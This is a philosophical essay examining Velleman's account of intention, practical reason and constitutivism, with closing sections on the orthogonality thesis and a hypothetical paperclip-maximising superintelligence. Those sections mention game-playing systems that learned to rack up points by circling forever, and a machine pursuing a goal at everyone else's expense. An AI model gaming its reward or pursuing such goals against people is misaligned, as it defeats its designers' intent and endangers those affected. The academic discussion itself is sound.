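The analysis is less convincing when the condition is that the person doesn't fail. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that a basketball player can rationally intend to sink a free throw only on condition that he doesn't shoot it wrongly, and that the cyclist intends to stop only on condition that he keeps control of himself. But almost anyone can believe that he will sink a free throw unless he shoots it wrongly, and someone who believes this has predicted hardly anything about what will happen.

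Velleman in particular cannot rely on such beliefs. In his account, an expectation moves you because you would be wrong if you did something else. If the cyclist expects only to stop *unless he forgets*, he isn't wrong when he rides past, so the expectation does little to help him remember. Velleman later held that an intention is a way of accepting something as true in order to make it true. This view suits the cyclist better, since he might accept that he will stop while doubting it. But people can accept things for a purpose without believing them, so the demands on plans would no longer follow so directly from the demands on belief.

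Many philosophers rely on how people talk to support the claim that intending involves believing. Paul Grice imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When his friend says he will enjoy it, the man answers that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by evening. The friend is baffled and complains that the man should have said he intended to go *if he could*.

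Levy thinks this is a fact about conversation, not about intention. When a man says he is going to do something, his hearers are entitled to assume he expects to do it, but he could intend to do it without expecting to. Levy contrasts this with "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", which is absurd to think as well as to say, whereas it is not clearly absurd to be determined to do something without believing that one will. Anscombe described a man who is as certain as possible that he will break under torture and yet is determined not to.

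Velleman also argues from planning that if he is agnostic about whether he will be in Chicago on Tuesday, no one has reason to plan on his being there. Levy answers that other people can rely on Velleman's having *told* them he will be there, and that Velleman can make tentative plans if he thinks there is a reasonable chance he will be. This reply is less persuasive than the point about conversation. People do make tentative plans around things they think are likely, but they also buy nonrefundable tickets, and it would be strange to do that while regarding the trip as an open question. Levy claims only to have shown that the main supports for intention cognitivism are weak enough for us to withhold judgment.

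### What Petra foresees

Petra expects her flight to get her to Paris and to contribute to global warming, but she intends only to reach Paris. Bratman argues that anyone who treats intentions as beliefs will have trouble explaining the difference.

Marušić and Schwenkler answer that the two beliefs have different grounds. Petra believes that she will fly because she thinks the trip is worthwhile, and she believes that she will pollute because of what she knows about aeroplanes. A critic might object that both beliefs came out of the same deliberation, since she weighed the pollution before deciding to go. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that the beliefs still have different places in her view of the future. She will both buy a ticket and pollute because she is flying to Paris, but the flight is her purpose in buying the ticket and the cause of the pollution.

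Velleman's definition of an intention applies more directly to Petra's case. It requires a desire for the expectation to come true, which is why the insomniac who expects to lie awake doesn't intend to. Petra has no desire to pollute, so she doesn't intend to either.

If people are motivated to make their expectations about themselves come true, however, Petra should feel some slight pull toward polluting. Yet she wouldn't look for another way to pollute if the airline switched to a clean fuel, whereas she might look for a train to Paris if its workers went on strike. Velleman can explain this by saying that going to Paris makes sense to her and going out of her way to pollute does not. That is a good answer, but it explains her behavior mostly by the motives that make a trip to Paris intelligible, and very little by her expectation alone.

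### Believing ahead of the evidence

Wanting something to be true is not evidence that it is. The woman choosing between soup and a sandwich has no evidence, before she decides, that she will have the soup. If she concludes that she will because soup appeals to her, she seems to be reasoning like someone who believes he will win the lottery because he needs the money. Grice noticed this problem in 1971 and described such a belief as a licensed kind of wishful thinking.

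Clark writes in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that the philosopher Sarah Paul classes Grice among those who think people *infer* what they will do. On such an account, the woman first intends to have soup, then infers from that intention, and from her record of doing what she intends, that she will have it. Her belief then has proper evidence, but it comes after the intention and so cannot be the same thing. Clark prefers a middle position, on which intending to do something always comes with a belief that one will do it, but the intention is neither that belief nor a premise from which one infers it.

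Velleman answers that forming the belief gives the woman evidence for it. Once she expects to have soup, she is aware of expecting it and knows that she tends to do what she expects. As Levy reports, she may therefore "jump to the conclusion" that she will have soup.

In October 1992, a reviewer of Velleman's *Practical Reflection* argued in *The Philosophical Review* that an expectation like this can never be knowledge. The reviewer gave three reasons:

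- **It isn't caused by the facts.** The woman's expectation brings about her lunch, not the other way round.
- **It isn't justified.** Even if evidence for the expectation appears the instant she forms it, forming it comes first in logical order, so she forms it without evidence.
- **It isn't true.** A belief has to be true because of something that doesn't depend on it, and her lunch depends on her expectation. If earlier causes made the expectation true instead, she would have been wrong to expect the sandwich, and Velleman says that she would have been right either way.

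The reviewer also denied that ordering lunch is a counterexample, arguing that saying "I'll have the salad" to a waiter is two acts, an order and then a prediction that relies on it.

The argument about truth is the weakest. If you believe that somebody has a belief, your belief would be true even if it were the only belief in the world. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, explains the mistake in such arguments. Whether a belief is correct must depend on whether what is believed is so, but the belief itself may have made it so. The argument about causes also rules out too much, since tomorrow's sunrise doesn't cause anyone's belief today that the sun will rise.

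The argument about justification is more serious, and Antill gives a sharper version of it. Someone who already has a self-fulfilling belief, and knows that it is self-fulfilling, has good evidence that it is true. But someone still making up her mind will be right *whatever* she believes, and that guarantee gives her no more reason to believe that she will have the soup than that she won't.

Antill's own solution is that people in this position should believe whatever would be best if it were true, which he distinguishes from whatever it would be useful to believe. If someone offered you money to believe that the moon was square, the benefit would come from having the belief, not from the moon's being square. But suppose a rich eccentric has promised you a million dollars if you expect to become a millionaire. Here the good outcome is the one you would believe in, and believing in it would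 make it happen. In such cases, Antill argues, the goodness of an outcome can be a real reason to believe that it will happen, because you are in effect deciding that it will.

Velleman would have the woman choose on a different basis, by expecting to do whatever would make more sense. Her reasoning would still be theoretical, since people look for explanations in every kind of inquiry. But an explanation normally supports a belief by accounting for something that has already happened, and she hasn't had lunch yet. The fact that the soup would make sense isn't evidence that she will have it unless she generally does what makes sense to her. On Velleman's theory she does, so she has some evidence in advance. But if she relies on it, she is predicting her lunch from her own psychology, and the critics accuse Velleman of reducing decisions to this kind of prediction.

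He can admit this and still deny that her evidence settles the matter. The evidence shows what she is likely to conclude, but until she reaches that conclusion, she could make the other prediction come true.

Langton's *Intention as Faith* (2004) discusses a case from William James in which a belief goes further beyond the evidence. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap, and he has never made one like it. Confidence will steady his feet, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, and fall.

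Marušić and Schwenkler deny that intentions are leaps of faith of this kind. They argue that an intention is the belief of someone committed to making it true, not just a belief that comes true because someone has it. The woman at lunch only has to order the soup, whereas the climber can't simply decide to land safely. Setiya's explanation of the difference is that knowing how to do something already entitles people to believe they will do it when they intend to. This seems right about the climber, who doesn't know how to make the leap. But it doesn't explain what entitles the woman to believe she will order the soup rather than a sandwich, since she knows how to order both.

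The two approaches give different advice to a smoker who has tried five times to give up. Marušić and Schwenkler think she need not conclude from evidence of difficulty that she will fail. She can respond to it by avoiding temptation or strengthening her resolve. Velleman permits only predictions that would come true, and her record suggests that "I'm giving up" would not. He would do better to recommend something smaller, such as "I'm not smoking today."

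### Knowing what one is doing

Levy raises a further problem about knowledge of the future. People often know what they are doing even when an observer couldn't tell. A man reading the newspaper on his couch may be making bread, because he is waiting for the dough to rise. Such knowledge is fairly secure, since a detour or an interruption doesn't make it false. Someone can be flying to Nepal, for example, even if he never gets there. Beliefs about what one *will* do are less secure, because a man who intends to visit a certain café the next time he is in Paris may forget or change his mind.

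This matters to Velleman because he thinks that people know what they are doing *by* knowing what they are going to do. He can answer that his theory requires people to know only what they will do in the next moment. Levy allows that someone on his way to the cafeteria for soup may well know that he will have it, but thinks it would be arbitrary to limit intention cognitivism to such cases. Velleman has a reason for the limit, since the drive he describes is a wish to know what one is doing as one does it. But people need consistency mainly among their plans for next month or next year. If distant intentions need not involve beliefs, demands on belief can't explain why those plans have to fit together.

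### Butter and margarine

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his notes. Intentions seem to be like the shopping list, and beliefs like the detective's notes.

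Marušić and Schwenkler point out that a person's statement and conduct can both be at fault. If you say "I will go to Peter's party" and then don't go, you have said something false, as Anscombe herself accepted. So a failed intention may include a false belief, but that doesn't explain why we blame the conduct.

According to Velleman, the shopper accepted "I'm going to buy butter" in order to make it true, while the detective accepted his sentence in order to record what was already true. On this view, both represent the purchase as a fact, but with different aims. This accounts well for the moment when the shopper notices the margarine in his basket and wonders what he is doing, since he didn't know what he was doing while he was picking it up.

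The view accounts less well for how people correct their mistakes. In Levy's example, someone who means to make Breakfast tea absent-mindedly reaches for a chamomile teabag, then swaps the bags when he notices. If he only wanted to know what he was doing, he could just as well think "So I'm making chamomile" and carry on. Velleman has to say that a preference for Breakfast tea would explain making it, while nothing would explain making chamomile. If he likes both equally, he has little reason to swap them, and many people would drink the chamomile, though they would still say that they had picked up the wrong teabag.

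Langton also objects that Velleman's theory makes people mistaken about one of their aims, and not merely unaware of it, whenever they intend anything. This is strange in a theory that makes intention a kind of self-knowledge. On the theory, a shopper's belief that she will buy butter makes her buy it because she has a background aim of knowing what she is doing. But if someone asked whether that was her aim in putting the butter in her basket, she would say no. By contrast, someone who has just crossed a room might, if asked, say he supposed he was aiming to avoid hurting himself. Velleman can reply that the shopper's "no" is correct about her ends, since she went to the shop for butter and not for knowledge. But he still needs to explain why her background aim should be so much harder to recognise than the aim of not getting hurt.

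### Is there still a decision?

Marušić and Schwenkler adapt another of Anscombe's examples, in which two students each say "I am going to fail this exam." One hasn't studied. The other plans to fail because he hopes it will impress someone he is in love with. Both believe they will fail, but only the second has decided to. If you ask them why they will fail, the first gives evidence and the second explains the point of failing.

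Because of such cases, Marušić and Schwenkler accept one of the claims that Bratman found in Velleman and reject the other. They hold that intentions are beliefs, but that people reach them by a distinctive kind of reasoning about what is worth doing and how to do it. On their view, deciding clearly differs from predicting, though both end in a belief about what will happen.

Since Velleman thinks both students reason about what is true, he locates the difference between them in the effects of their conclusions. The first student would fail whether or not he expected to, while the second will fail partly because he has concluded that he will. This difference is real, and it keeps the second student responsible for his result, so Velleman's view still leaves room for practical reasoning. His explanation of practical reasoning is more ambitious than Marušić and Schwenkler's, because they take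 it for granted and he tries to build it out of curiosity and self-fulfilling belief. His explanation is also more open to objection, since it implies that the second student chooses failure because it makes sense to him, when the student would probably say that he chose it because it was worth it.

Bratman explains the demands on plans without appealing to belief. Millgram illustrates Bratman's early view with Timna, who plans to spend the next two hours studying and so doesn't have to think about the cinema or the gym. People have limited time and attention, and plans help them only if they rarely reconsider those plans. Consistent beliefs alone would not give Timna this stability. If she changed her mind every five minutes and updated her expectations each time, her beliefs would be consistent throughout, but she wouldn't get much studying done.

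## Why should an agent accept the standard that the aim sets?

Bratman and Velleman disagree about why plans have to be consistent, but a sceptic could ask either of them why consistency should matter to anyone. For Velleman, the question applies to everything people do. Suppose he is right that all agents want to make sense of their behaviour. The woman in the bar then has a motive for going home, since she could explain that better than staying, but it doesn't obviously follow that she *ought* to. People also act out of spite, and few of us think spite gives them good reasons. In 2004 Velleman himself asked what gives the drive toward self-understanding "rational authority as opposed to brute motivational force".

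### An open question

Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, asks what people notice when they notice a reason. Someone who catches a glass on purpose is aware that her wish to save it would explain her putting out her hand. Let *E* be this property of helping to explain an action. Hussain considers two ways in which E might be related to being a reason:

- Having E might *make* something a reason without being the same thing. The catcher could then notice that her wish has E and fail to notice that it is a reason, so Velleman would still have to explain how people recognise reasons.
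- Having E might *be* the same thing as being a reason. Against this, Hussain raises the open question argument, which G. E. Moore used against definitions of goodness. If "good" just meant "pleasant", nobody could sensibly ask whether something pleasant was good. Similarly, a man can ask, "Spite would explain my sending this letter, but is it any reason to send it?"

A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that two concepts can pick out one property. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Hussain replies that someone who thinks of her hunger only as explaining her eating is not yet thinking of it as justifying anything. Velleman agrees, but holds that she can still respond to it as a reason.

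He also denies that the question is open for anyone who is deciding what to do:

1. A person who asks "Ought I to do what makes sense?" is thinking about what to do.
2. Thinking about what to do involves looking for something she would understand herself doing.
3. She therefore already has the aim, and cannot be indifferent to what would make sense.
4. If she really were indifferent, she would have stopped deciding, and nothing would be a reason for her to act.

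This may show that she can't help caring about the answer, but Moore's test is whether she can sensibly ask the question. A man terrified of dogs can't help caring whether one is in the room, yet he can still sensibly ask whether dogs are worth fearing.

Hussain also doubts that a mechanism can supply a rule, because following a rule requires being able to break it. He imagines two computers playing chess. Both have mechanisms for winning, but one occasionally makes an illegal move while the other is backing up its memory and doesn't detect it. We want to call this cheating, but we can't if playing chess just consists in having mechanisms that keep to the rules, because then the computer that makes illegal moves is playing a different game and hasn't broken any of that game's rules.

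Velleman once made this kind of mistake by claiming that action aims at autonomy. He dropped the idea when critics pointed out that every autonomous action would then be correct (Silverstein 2016, *Teleology and Normativity*). Self-understanding does better, because a person can aim at it and miss. But Velleman still needs a way to tell a mechanism that aims at one thing and fails from a mechanism that succeeds at something else. He answers that we have to mention what the agent aims at or what the mechanism is *for*, and he doesn't try to explain purposes away. Hussain then wonders what the theory has achieved, since Velleman set out to fit agency into a world where events simply cause other events.

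### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch made the best-known objection to constitutivism in papers of 2006 and 2011, and *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) reconstructs it. Someone who wants to play chess has to follow its rules, but she could instead play *shmess*, a similar game with different rules, and she seems to need a reason to choose one over the other. Similarly, a shmagent is as much like an agent as possible but does not aim to understand itself. Why be an agent rather than a shmagent? If there is no reason, the standards of agency look as optional as the rules of chess. If there is a reason, it apparently has to come from something other than the aim, and then the aim is not the source of all reasons.

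Leffler puts the argument in two premises. If the conditions of agency explain our reasons, we must be unable to escape those conditions. But we can escape them by being shmagents, so constitutivism is false.

Velleman's answer to Hussain also applies to Enoch. Nobody outside what he calls the "agency game" can ask whether to join it, because asking is already thinking about what to do. Someone inside can decide to leave, for example by jumping off a bridge, but that decision is a last exercise of agency.

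Leffler explains that Luca Ferrero has developed this reply by pointing to two differences between agency and chess. Agency has the "largest jurisdiction", because playing chess, playing shmess and refusing to play anything are all actions. It is also closed under reflection, since anyone who wonders whether to give up being an agent uses her agency to do so. The second premise is therefore false of anyone who can ask Enoch's question.

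Enoch was not persuaded, because he thought that moving from "you inescapably do this" to "you should do this" was no better than moving from "you actually do this" to "you should", "not even the tiniest little bit". He added that the sceptic isn't a real opponent whom we can defeat by catching him in an inconsistency. If a man shouts that nobody should ever shout, his hypocrisy doesn't show that his claim is false.

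Ferrero concedes much of this. He uses inescapability only to show that agents can't step outside agency and ask for a reason to be agents. He thinks the authority of agency's standards needs a separate explanation. Separating the two questions is sensible, but it means his argument doesn't show why the woman in the bar should go home.

Velleman has another reply that doesn't depend on whether anyone can ask the question. He says reasons for acting are not reasons to become or remain an agent, and they apply to people only as agents. A father has reasons to feed his children whether or not he had any reason to become a father. Similarly, agents could have reasons because they are agents, even if nothing counts in favour of being one. I think this is the right answer to the demand for a reason to be an agent, but Velleman still has to explain how the aim gives agents reasons.

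Evan Tiffany, another critic whom Leffler discusses, accepts that nobody can opt out of agency in some minimal sense, but thinks this minimal agency is too thin to support demanding standards. Leffler replies that Tiffany begs the question against constitutivists, who think agency includes much more. Velleman still has to show that agency does include more. Someone who asks "Why should I make sense?" presumably knows that she is asking a question and roughly why. But as Katsafanas argued, it doesn't follow that she wants the fuller understanding that Velleman's standard requires.

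### Martians with reasons

Leffler thinks Ferrero's reply works against Enoch's original shmagent but not against a more sophisticated one. He imagines intelligent, well-informed Martians whose behaviour comes entirely from beliefs and desires, as in the standard story. They weigh facts that seem to them to count for or against a course of action, and they reach conclusions about what to do. He also imagines Saturnians, who are moved to act by single states that also represent the world. Leffler's main target is Korsgaard, whose agents have to be guided by a principle they could will everyone to follow. To adapt the case to Velleman, we can suppose the Martians have no wish to understand themselves.

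By Velleman's definition the Martians are not agents, yet they seem to have reasons, and they can ask from outside agency whether to become agents. Silverstein argued in an earlier paper that asking whether to become an agent makes no sense, because only agents can act, so only agents can have reasons for acting. Leffler answers that whatever the Martians have plays exactly the same part in their lives as reasons play in ours. It wouldn't help to say that human beings could never turn into Martians, because a good theory of reasons ought to explain the Martians' reasons too.

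Velleman would deny that the Martians could deliberate, since nothing in them would play the agent's role in weighing one desire against another, so the example alone can't refute him. But anyone who agreed with Hazlett about the bagel, or who thinks that a wish to do what is worth doing could play that role, will find the Martians easy to imagine.

### A norm that people adopt

In his reply to Hussain, Velleman admits that people could be stuck with their intellectual drives and still wonder why those drives should determine what counts as a reason. He then borrows the philosopher Nishi Shah's idea that when we call a state of mind a belief, we partly express our acceptance of a norm that it ought to be true. This norm suits us because our minds already regulate many of our thoughts for truth. By accepting it, we endorse that part of our nature and commit ourselves to making it more consistent.

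Shah also argued against reducing the norm to a mechanism, and Singh's *What's in an Aim?* sets out his argument as a dilemma. When people ask themselves whether to believe that it is raining, they consider only whether it is raining. If a disposition toward truth is strong enough to explain this, it should also prevent wishful thinking, but people do think wishfully. If it is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, it can't explain why only evidence counts when people deliberate about what to believe. Velleman gave up the reduction in the case of belief, and he and Shah published a joint paper on the subject in 2005.

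Velleman gives a similar account of the norm for action. People already tend to do what makes sense to them. If they also adopt the norm that they *should* do so, they acquire a general description of how they behave, which helps them understand themselves. They then have a further incentive to follow the norm, since breaking it would make that description false. In his words, the process by which people come to know what they are doing "affirms itself".

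As psychology this is plausible, since people often turn their habits into principles. But it weakens the original project considerably. Velleman wanted a fact about action that would generate standards for everyone who acts. On the new account, the fact explains why people *accept* a standard, and someone who hasn't accepted it has apparently made no mistake. Velleman notices that the norm for action is less secure than the norm for belief. Almost everyone agrees that false beliefs are incorrect, but many philosophers think that whether an action can be explained has nothing to do with whether it is correct. He replies that people constantly discuss what it "makes sense" to do, though he can't rule out that they just mean what there is most reason to do.

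Even by the standard itself, some agents may have no reason to accept it. Consider a convinced utilitarian, who thinks that the only reason to do anything is that it makes people happier. In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman says that it will make no sense for someone with this kind of self-conception to take other considerations into account. Whether she could explain an action is one of those other considerations, so it would be more in character for her to dismiss it as arbitrary than to treat it as the basis of her reasons. By Velleman's own standard, then, she deliberates correctly when she concludes that his standard has no authority.

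A utilitarian might still value self-understanding because people who understand themselves do more good. But she would then value it as a means to doing good, not as what makes something a reason. Velleman could also say that if she distrusts the aim behind all her deliberation, she should distrust the reasoning that made her a utilitarian. Perhaps she should, but she would then doubt everything, and that doesn't support the aim.

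The utilitarian's case also weakens Velleman's claim to have found a middle way between internal and external reasons. Philosophers who base reasons on what a person wants usually exclude wants that the person rejects, such as the unwilling addict's craving. If the utilitarian rejects her aim of understanding herself, it is hard to see why these philosophers should count it just because she can't get rid of it.

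### From success to correctness

Five years after this concession, in *How We Get Along*, Velleman argued more directly that having an aim establishes a criterion of success, which in turn yields a criterion of correctness. Silverstein accepts the first step but rejects the second. If you try to throw a crumpled piece of paper into the bin, you succeed if it lands there, because that was your aim, but it doesn't follow that you had any reason to throw it. Likewise, Silverstein isn't criticizing his wife when he says she would make a terrible assassin.

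Velleman could close the gap by assuming that people have reason to pursue their aims. But his theory would then rest on a claim about what people ought to do, and he had promised a foundation without one. It doesn't help that every agent has the aim. Singh points out that this explains why the standard applies to all agents and not just some, but not why it has authority over anyone at all.

Silverstein tries to rescue constitutivism with a claim about what reasons are. He argues that the aim of agency is also the aim of practical reasoning, and that reasons for action *just are* the considerations that figure in practical reasoning that achieves its aim. No further principle has to connect the two, just as none has to connect water with H₂O. This is more or less the second of Hussain's possibilities, so Silverstein has to answer the open question argument, and he is fairly optimistic that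 he can. I think he is right that Velleman needs a claim of this kind. But it makes the theory depend on its treatment of particular cases. Anyone who denies that a torturer's pleasure in the screams is a reason to go on will also reject Silverstein's account of reasons.

Singh thinks the trouble starts with the word "aim", which philosophers use in at least two senses. In one sense, an aim is a goal that guides what a person does. In the other, it is a standard of correctness. Beliefs don't have goals of their own, but they aim at truth in the sense that a belief is correct only if it is true. Although Velleman's slogan that action aims at self-understanding suggests that the standard belongs to the action itself, on his account it comes from a motive in the person that helps to cause the action. Singh complains that the view then looks like ordinary subjectivism about reasons, with the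 added claim that everyone shares one of the relevant motives.

Singh instead understands constitutive aims as commitments. Someone who believes that it is raining represents this as true in a way that commits her to its truth, and someone who is afraid of a dog commits herself to its being dangerous. Singh argues that in making such a commitment, people *will* that certain considerations, such as evidence of rain or signs that the dog bites, count as reasons. Singh compares this to conjuring, but holds that it really does create reasons.

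Promises do seem to create obligations in something like this way. But people can decline to make a promise, whereas on Singh's view anyone who seriously considers whether it is raining is already committed. If a motive people can't help having doesn't bind them, a commitment they can't help making may not bind them either.

### One aim or many?

All these replies assume that agents are stuck with a single aim. Clark challenges this assumption with his shrimp Alfredo objection, that a cook needs only the aim of understanding what he does about that dish. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, he grants Velleman's whole theory of reasons but argues that it doesn't give all agents a common motive.

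Clark distinguishes two claims about searching. The first, which is almost trivially true, is that anyone who searches for a thing must want to find that thing. The second is that there is a single thing that everyone who searches wants to find. Somebody might have a general wish to find things, and look for the world's largest frying pan just to satisfy it, but most people looking for their lost keys have no such wish. Similarly, a person who has never heard of shrimp Alfredo can lack the cook's aim and still be an agent, and the same may be true of every other dish and activity.

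Velleman answers that Clark has added a qualification to his analysis. Clark takes him to mean that someone making shrimp Alfredo is trying to do what makes sense *as regards making shrimp Alfredo*, whereas Velleman would stop at "makes sense". Only an aim without that qualification could help the cook choose between the shrimp and another dish.

Clark can point out that Velleman once described the aim of belief more narrowly. In 2000, Velleman wrote that a believer aims to get a particular proposition right, "not necessarily with any designs on truths in general". In 2014, he treated this aim as one instance of a general aim to believe anything only if it is true. The two statements are compatible, but the general aim still needs support, and a choice between dishes supports only an aim that covers those dishes.

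The cook may, however, face a much wider choice, such as whether to make dinner, phone his mother or apply for a job abroad. People can compare almost any two things they might do, and one general aim explains this more simply than a new aim for each choice. This is a good reply to Clark if people compare options by asking what would make sense. But someone who thinks they ask what would be best could use the same argument for a general aim of doing what is best.

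Velleman distinguishes between an aim that someone must have to be an agent and an aim that human beings can't help having, except when they are asleep or absorbed in something. He claims that self-understanding is both. Clark also suggests that Velleman could give up the first claim and keep the second. The demands of practical reason would then belong to the human point of view, not to that of agents as such. Velleman would have to rely on psychology to show that people have the aim, and other kinds of agent might lack it.

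## Which final ends could a person or a superintelligent machine with this aim have?

A final end is something a person pursues for its own sake, such as a friend's happiness or, for some people, visiting every railway station in the country. Velleman holds that agents do only what makes sense, and that they also need some other motive for doing it. The aim of making sense therefore can't supply final ends, only filter those that come from a person's other motives.

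Critics suspect that the aim of self-understanding rules out almost no final ends. In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, Walden (2018) raises this worry about constitutivism in general, asking whether a requirement to live in agreement with one's nature as an agent rules anything in or out. The charge, which Tiffany also makes, is that constitutivists use a generic idea of agency to show that nobody can escape it, but derive their standards from a richer kind of agency that people could do without. Walden points out that this charge applies only to particular arguments, so a better argument might avoid it.

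Whether it applies to Velleman depends on which ends his aim would exclude. The aim might exclude an end because the person can't understand wanting it, because it clashes with her other motives, or because it makes her behaviour hard to foresee.

### Strange, conflicting and unpredictable ends

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a hedonist whom the philosopher Derek Parfit invented. This man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony on a future Tuesday than the slightest pain on any other day, and nothing explains this indifference.

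A hedonist who never minds what happens to him on Tuesdays can cite that indifference to explain why he booked a painful operation for a Tuesday. He can't explain the indifference itself, but most people have some wants they can't explain. A woman who loves railway stations, for example, may have no idea why lighthouses don't interest her.

Velleman could still find something wrong with the hedonist's preference. He thinks that laughing at a joke makes sense partly because the joke resembles other things one laughs at. By the same reasoning, ignoring Tuesday's pain makes less sense for someone who dreads pain on every other day. The aim would give the hedonist some incentive to care about Tuesdays too. But if he has been like this all his life, his indifference is also one of the most dependable things he knows about himself.

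The aim has more effect on ends that people hide from themselves. Boswell discusses "Freudian Dave", who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. Dave can't say why he knelt, so Boswell denies that he has a reason in the full-blooded sense. On Velleman's theory, Dave should feel puzzled and tend to get up. But if he found out why he kneels, he could keep doing it without feeling puzzled.

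Conflicts between motives put more pressure on people to change. Velleman argues that a lazy person with ambitions would make more sense to herself if she overcame her laziness. Rees replies that this assumes she can't give up the ambitions instead, or would make less sense if she did. This is a good objection, because someone who stopped wanting to write a novel would easily make sense of her idle afternoons. The conflict gives her an incentive to drop one of the motives, but not specifically the laziness. Velleman also denies that inconsistency and ambivalence are always faults, so she might reasonably keep both.

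Ends that make one's life unpredictable are even easier to keep. A man who wants to live by chance might roll dice to decide where to spend each weekend. On Thursday he doesn't know where he will be on Saturday, but once he has rolled the dice, he knows where he is going and why. That is enough on Velleman's account, because agents need only short-term foresight. The aim would count against wanting to surprise oneself at every moment, which hardly anyone wants.

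The aim excludes few ends, but it discourages people from acting on motives they don't recognise, and it can tip a close choice between ends they already have. It also makes it hard to take up an end that nothing in one's character would explain. For example, a woman with no interest in trains could not simply decide tonight to devote her life to them. But someone who has a lasting motive and knows about it can usually pursue it under this aim, whatever the motive is.

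### Staying cruel

A person with this aim can also keep bad motives. Rees argues that some people with vices would not make more sense, to themselves or to anyone else, if they reformed, and that a person may even become more intelligible by becoming more vicious.

A hypothetical landlord has bullied his tenants for thirty years, and everybody, himself included, knows him as a hard man. One of his tenants falls ill, and he feels inclined to let her off the rent. This inclination has a pull of 5.5, and his wish for the money has a pull of 5.0. Demanding the rent makes much more sense to him, with an intelligibility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for letting her off. If he had no drive toward self-understanding, he would let her off. If the drive has a weight of 2, as in the example of the woman in the bar, demanding the rent totals 6.8 and letting her off totals 6.1, so he demands it.

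Velleman could object that the invented score of 0.3 may be too low, because the landlord's pity would explain an act of kindness quite well. But even if both options scored the same, the aim would favour neither. It would favour kindness only if kindness made more sense to the landlord than cruelty, and thirty years of bullying make that unlikely.

Hazlett finds a similar conservatism in Velleman's writing about society. Velleman holds that if people can't make "good, honest sense" of themselves without traditional gender roles, they shouldn't give those roles up. To Hazlett, this reasoning also seems to excuse a committed racist who can't make sense of herself sharing a drinking fountain with people she despises. He leaves open whether this counts against the view.

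People with this aim can still change. Velleman allows them to try out a new way of life even if they have to pretend at first. He could also stress the word "honest". A racist usually relies on false beliefs about other people and her own superiority, and someone with such beliefs doesn't understand herself very well. This is a fair answer about many racists, but not about the landlord, who may know exactly what he is like.

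### A push toward morality

Velleman says that the aim "pushes" people toward "our moral way of life", though he does not claim that it makes cruelty irrational for everyone. He calls this strategy "Kinda Kantian". He argues that it is easier to make sense of what you are doing with others if you share their values and know how such occasions usually go, and that deception makes it harder. He expects that, over the very long run, practical reasoning will lead people toward shared values, fewer lies and fewer needless distinctions between persons.

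Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, accepts this argument but thinks the morality it supports is too weak. If human psychology or culture had evolved differently, the push toward morality might have been weaker or allowed more exceptions. People would also deserve decent treatment only so far as they took part in practices that help others understand themselves, and an exclusive group might serve that purpose better than an open one. Walden also objects that all our obligations would really be to ourselves. Your helping me understand myself would give me at most a reason to "ape respect" for you. According to Walden, Velleman has since backed away even from the modest claim, because he thinks agency varies too much between societies.

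The point about contingency matters most for machines. People learn to understand themselves from parents, friends and neighbours, and they still need company to do it well, but a being that could understand itself without help might feel no push.

### Intelligence and final goals

In a paper mainly about machines, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine, one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes this from rationality because someone like Parfit's hedonist, who ignores pain on Tuesdays, could plan as well as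 anybody even if ignoring that pain is irrational.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. But he defends the thesis for goals that are simple enough to use and do not refer to the machine's own intelligence. He argues that, in theory, there are designs that would pursue any measurable goal equally well. To deny the thesis, someone would have to name a goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one.

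This argument is about what could exist, not what anyone is likely to build. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could make, though he thinks his arguments make it more likely that the thesis holds for them. He expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and warns that they may find out too late that they built in the wrong one. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like making paperclips than to give it anything like human values.

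In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a score that its designers specify. Designers can train very capable systems on almost any score, even a pointless one. Some systems trained to play video games learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

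Velleman can accept all of this, because the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and his theory is about agency. A very intelligent machine might have no wish to understand itself. Other philosophers have tried to derive more from agency. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth were right, no agent could consistently pursue paperclips at everyone else's expense. Velleman's theory doesn't rule out that goal unless the aim of self-understanding excludes it in some other way.

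### Paperclips

Suppose a machine wants above all to maximise the number of paperclips and also has Velleman's drive to do only what it can explain. Applying his theory to such a machine is an extrapolation, since his own example of an artificial agent is the robot that runs errands to the closet and the library.

The goal of making more paperclips is bizarre to us but not to the machine, which can explain every factory it builds by that goal. It might even be able to say where the goal came from, if it knew how its designers had trained it. Few people could trace their own final ends so exactly. The goal also has no odd exception, unlike the concerns of Parfit's hedonist, who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those on Tuesdays.

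The machine is also unlikely to have conflicting motives, because it has only one first-order motive. The landlord has to contend with his pity and the lazy novelist with her ambitions, but the machine has no motive against making paperclips. So it would have less trouble making sense of itself than almost any human being.

A superintelligent machine with this aim would also have no trouble foreseeing what it will do. Like a person, it may not know its plan for next year until it has worked the plan out. But once it has settled on its next step, it knows what it is doing and why, which is all Velleman requires.

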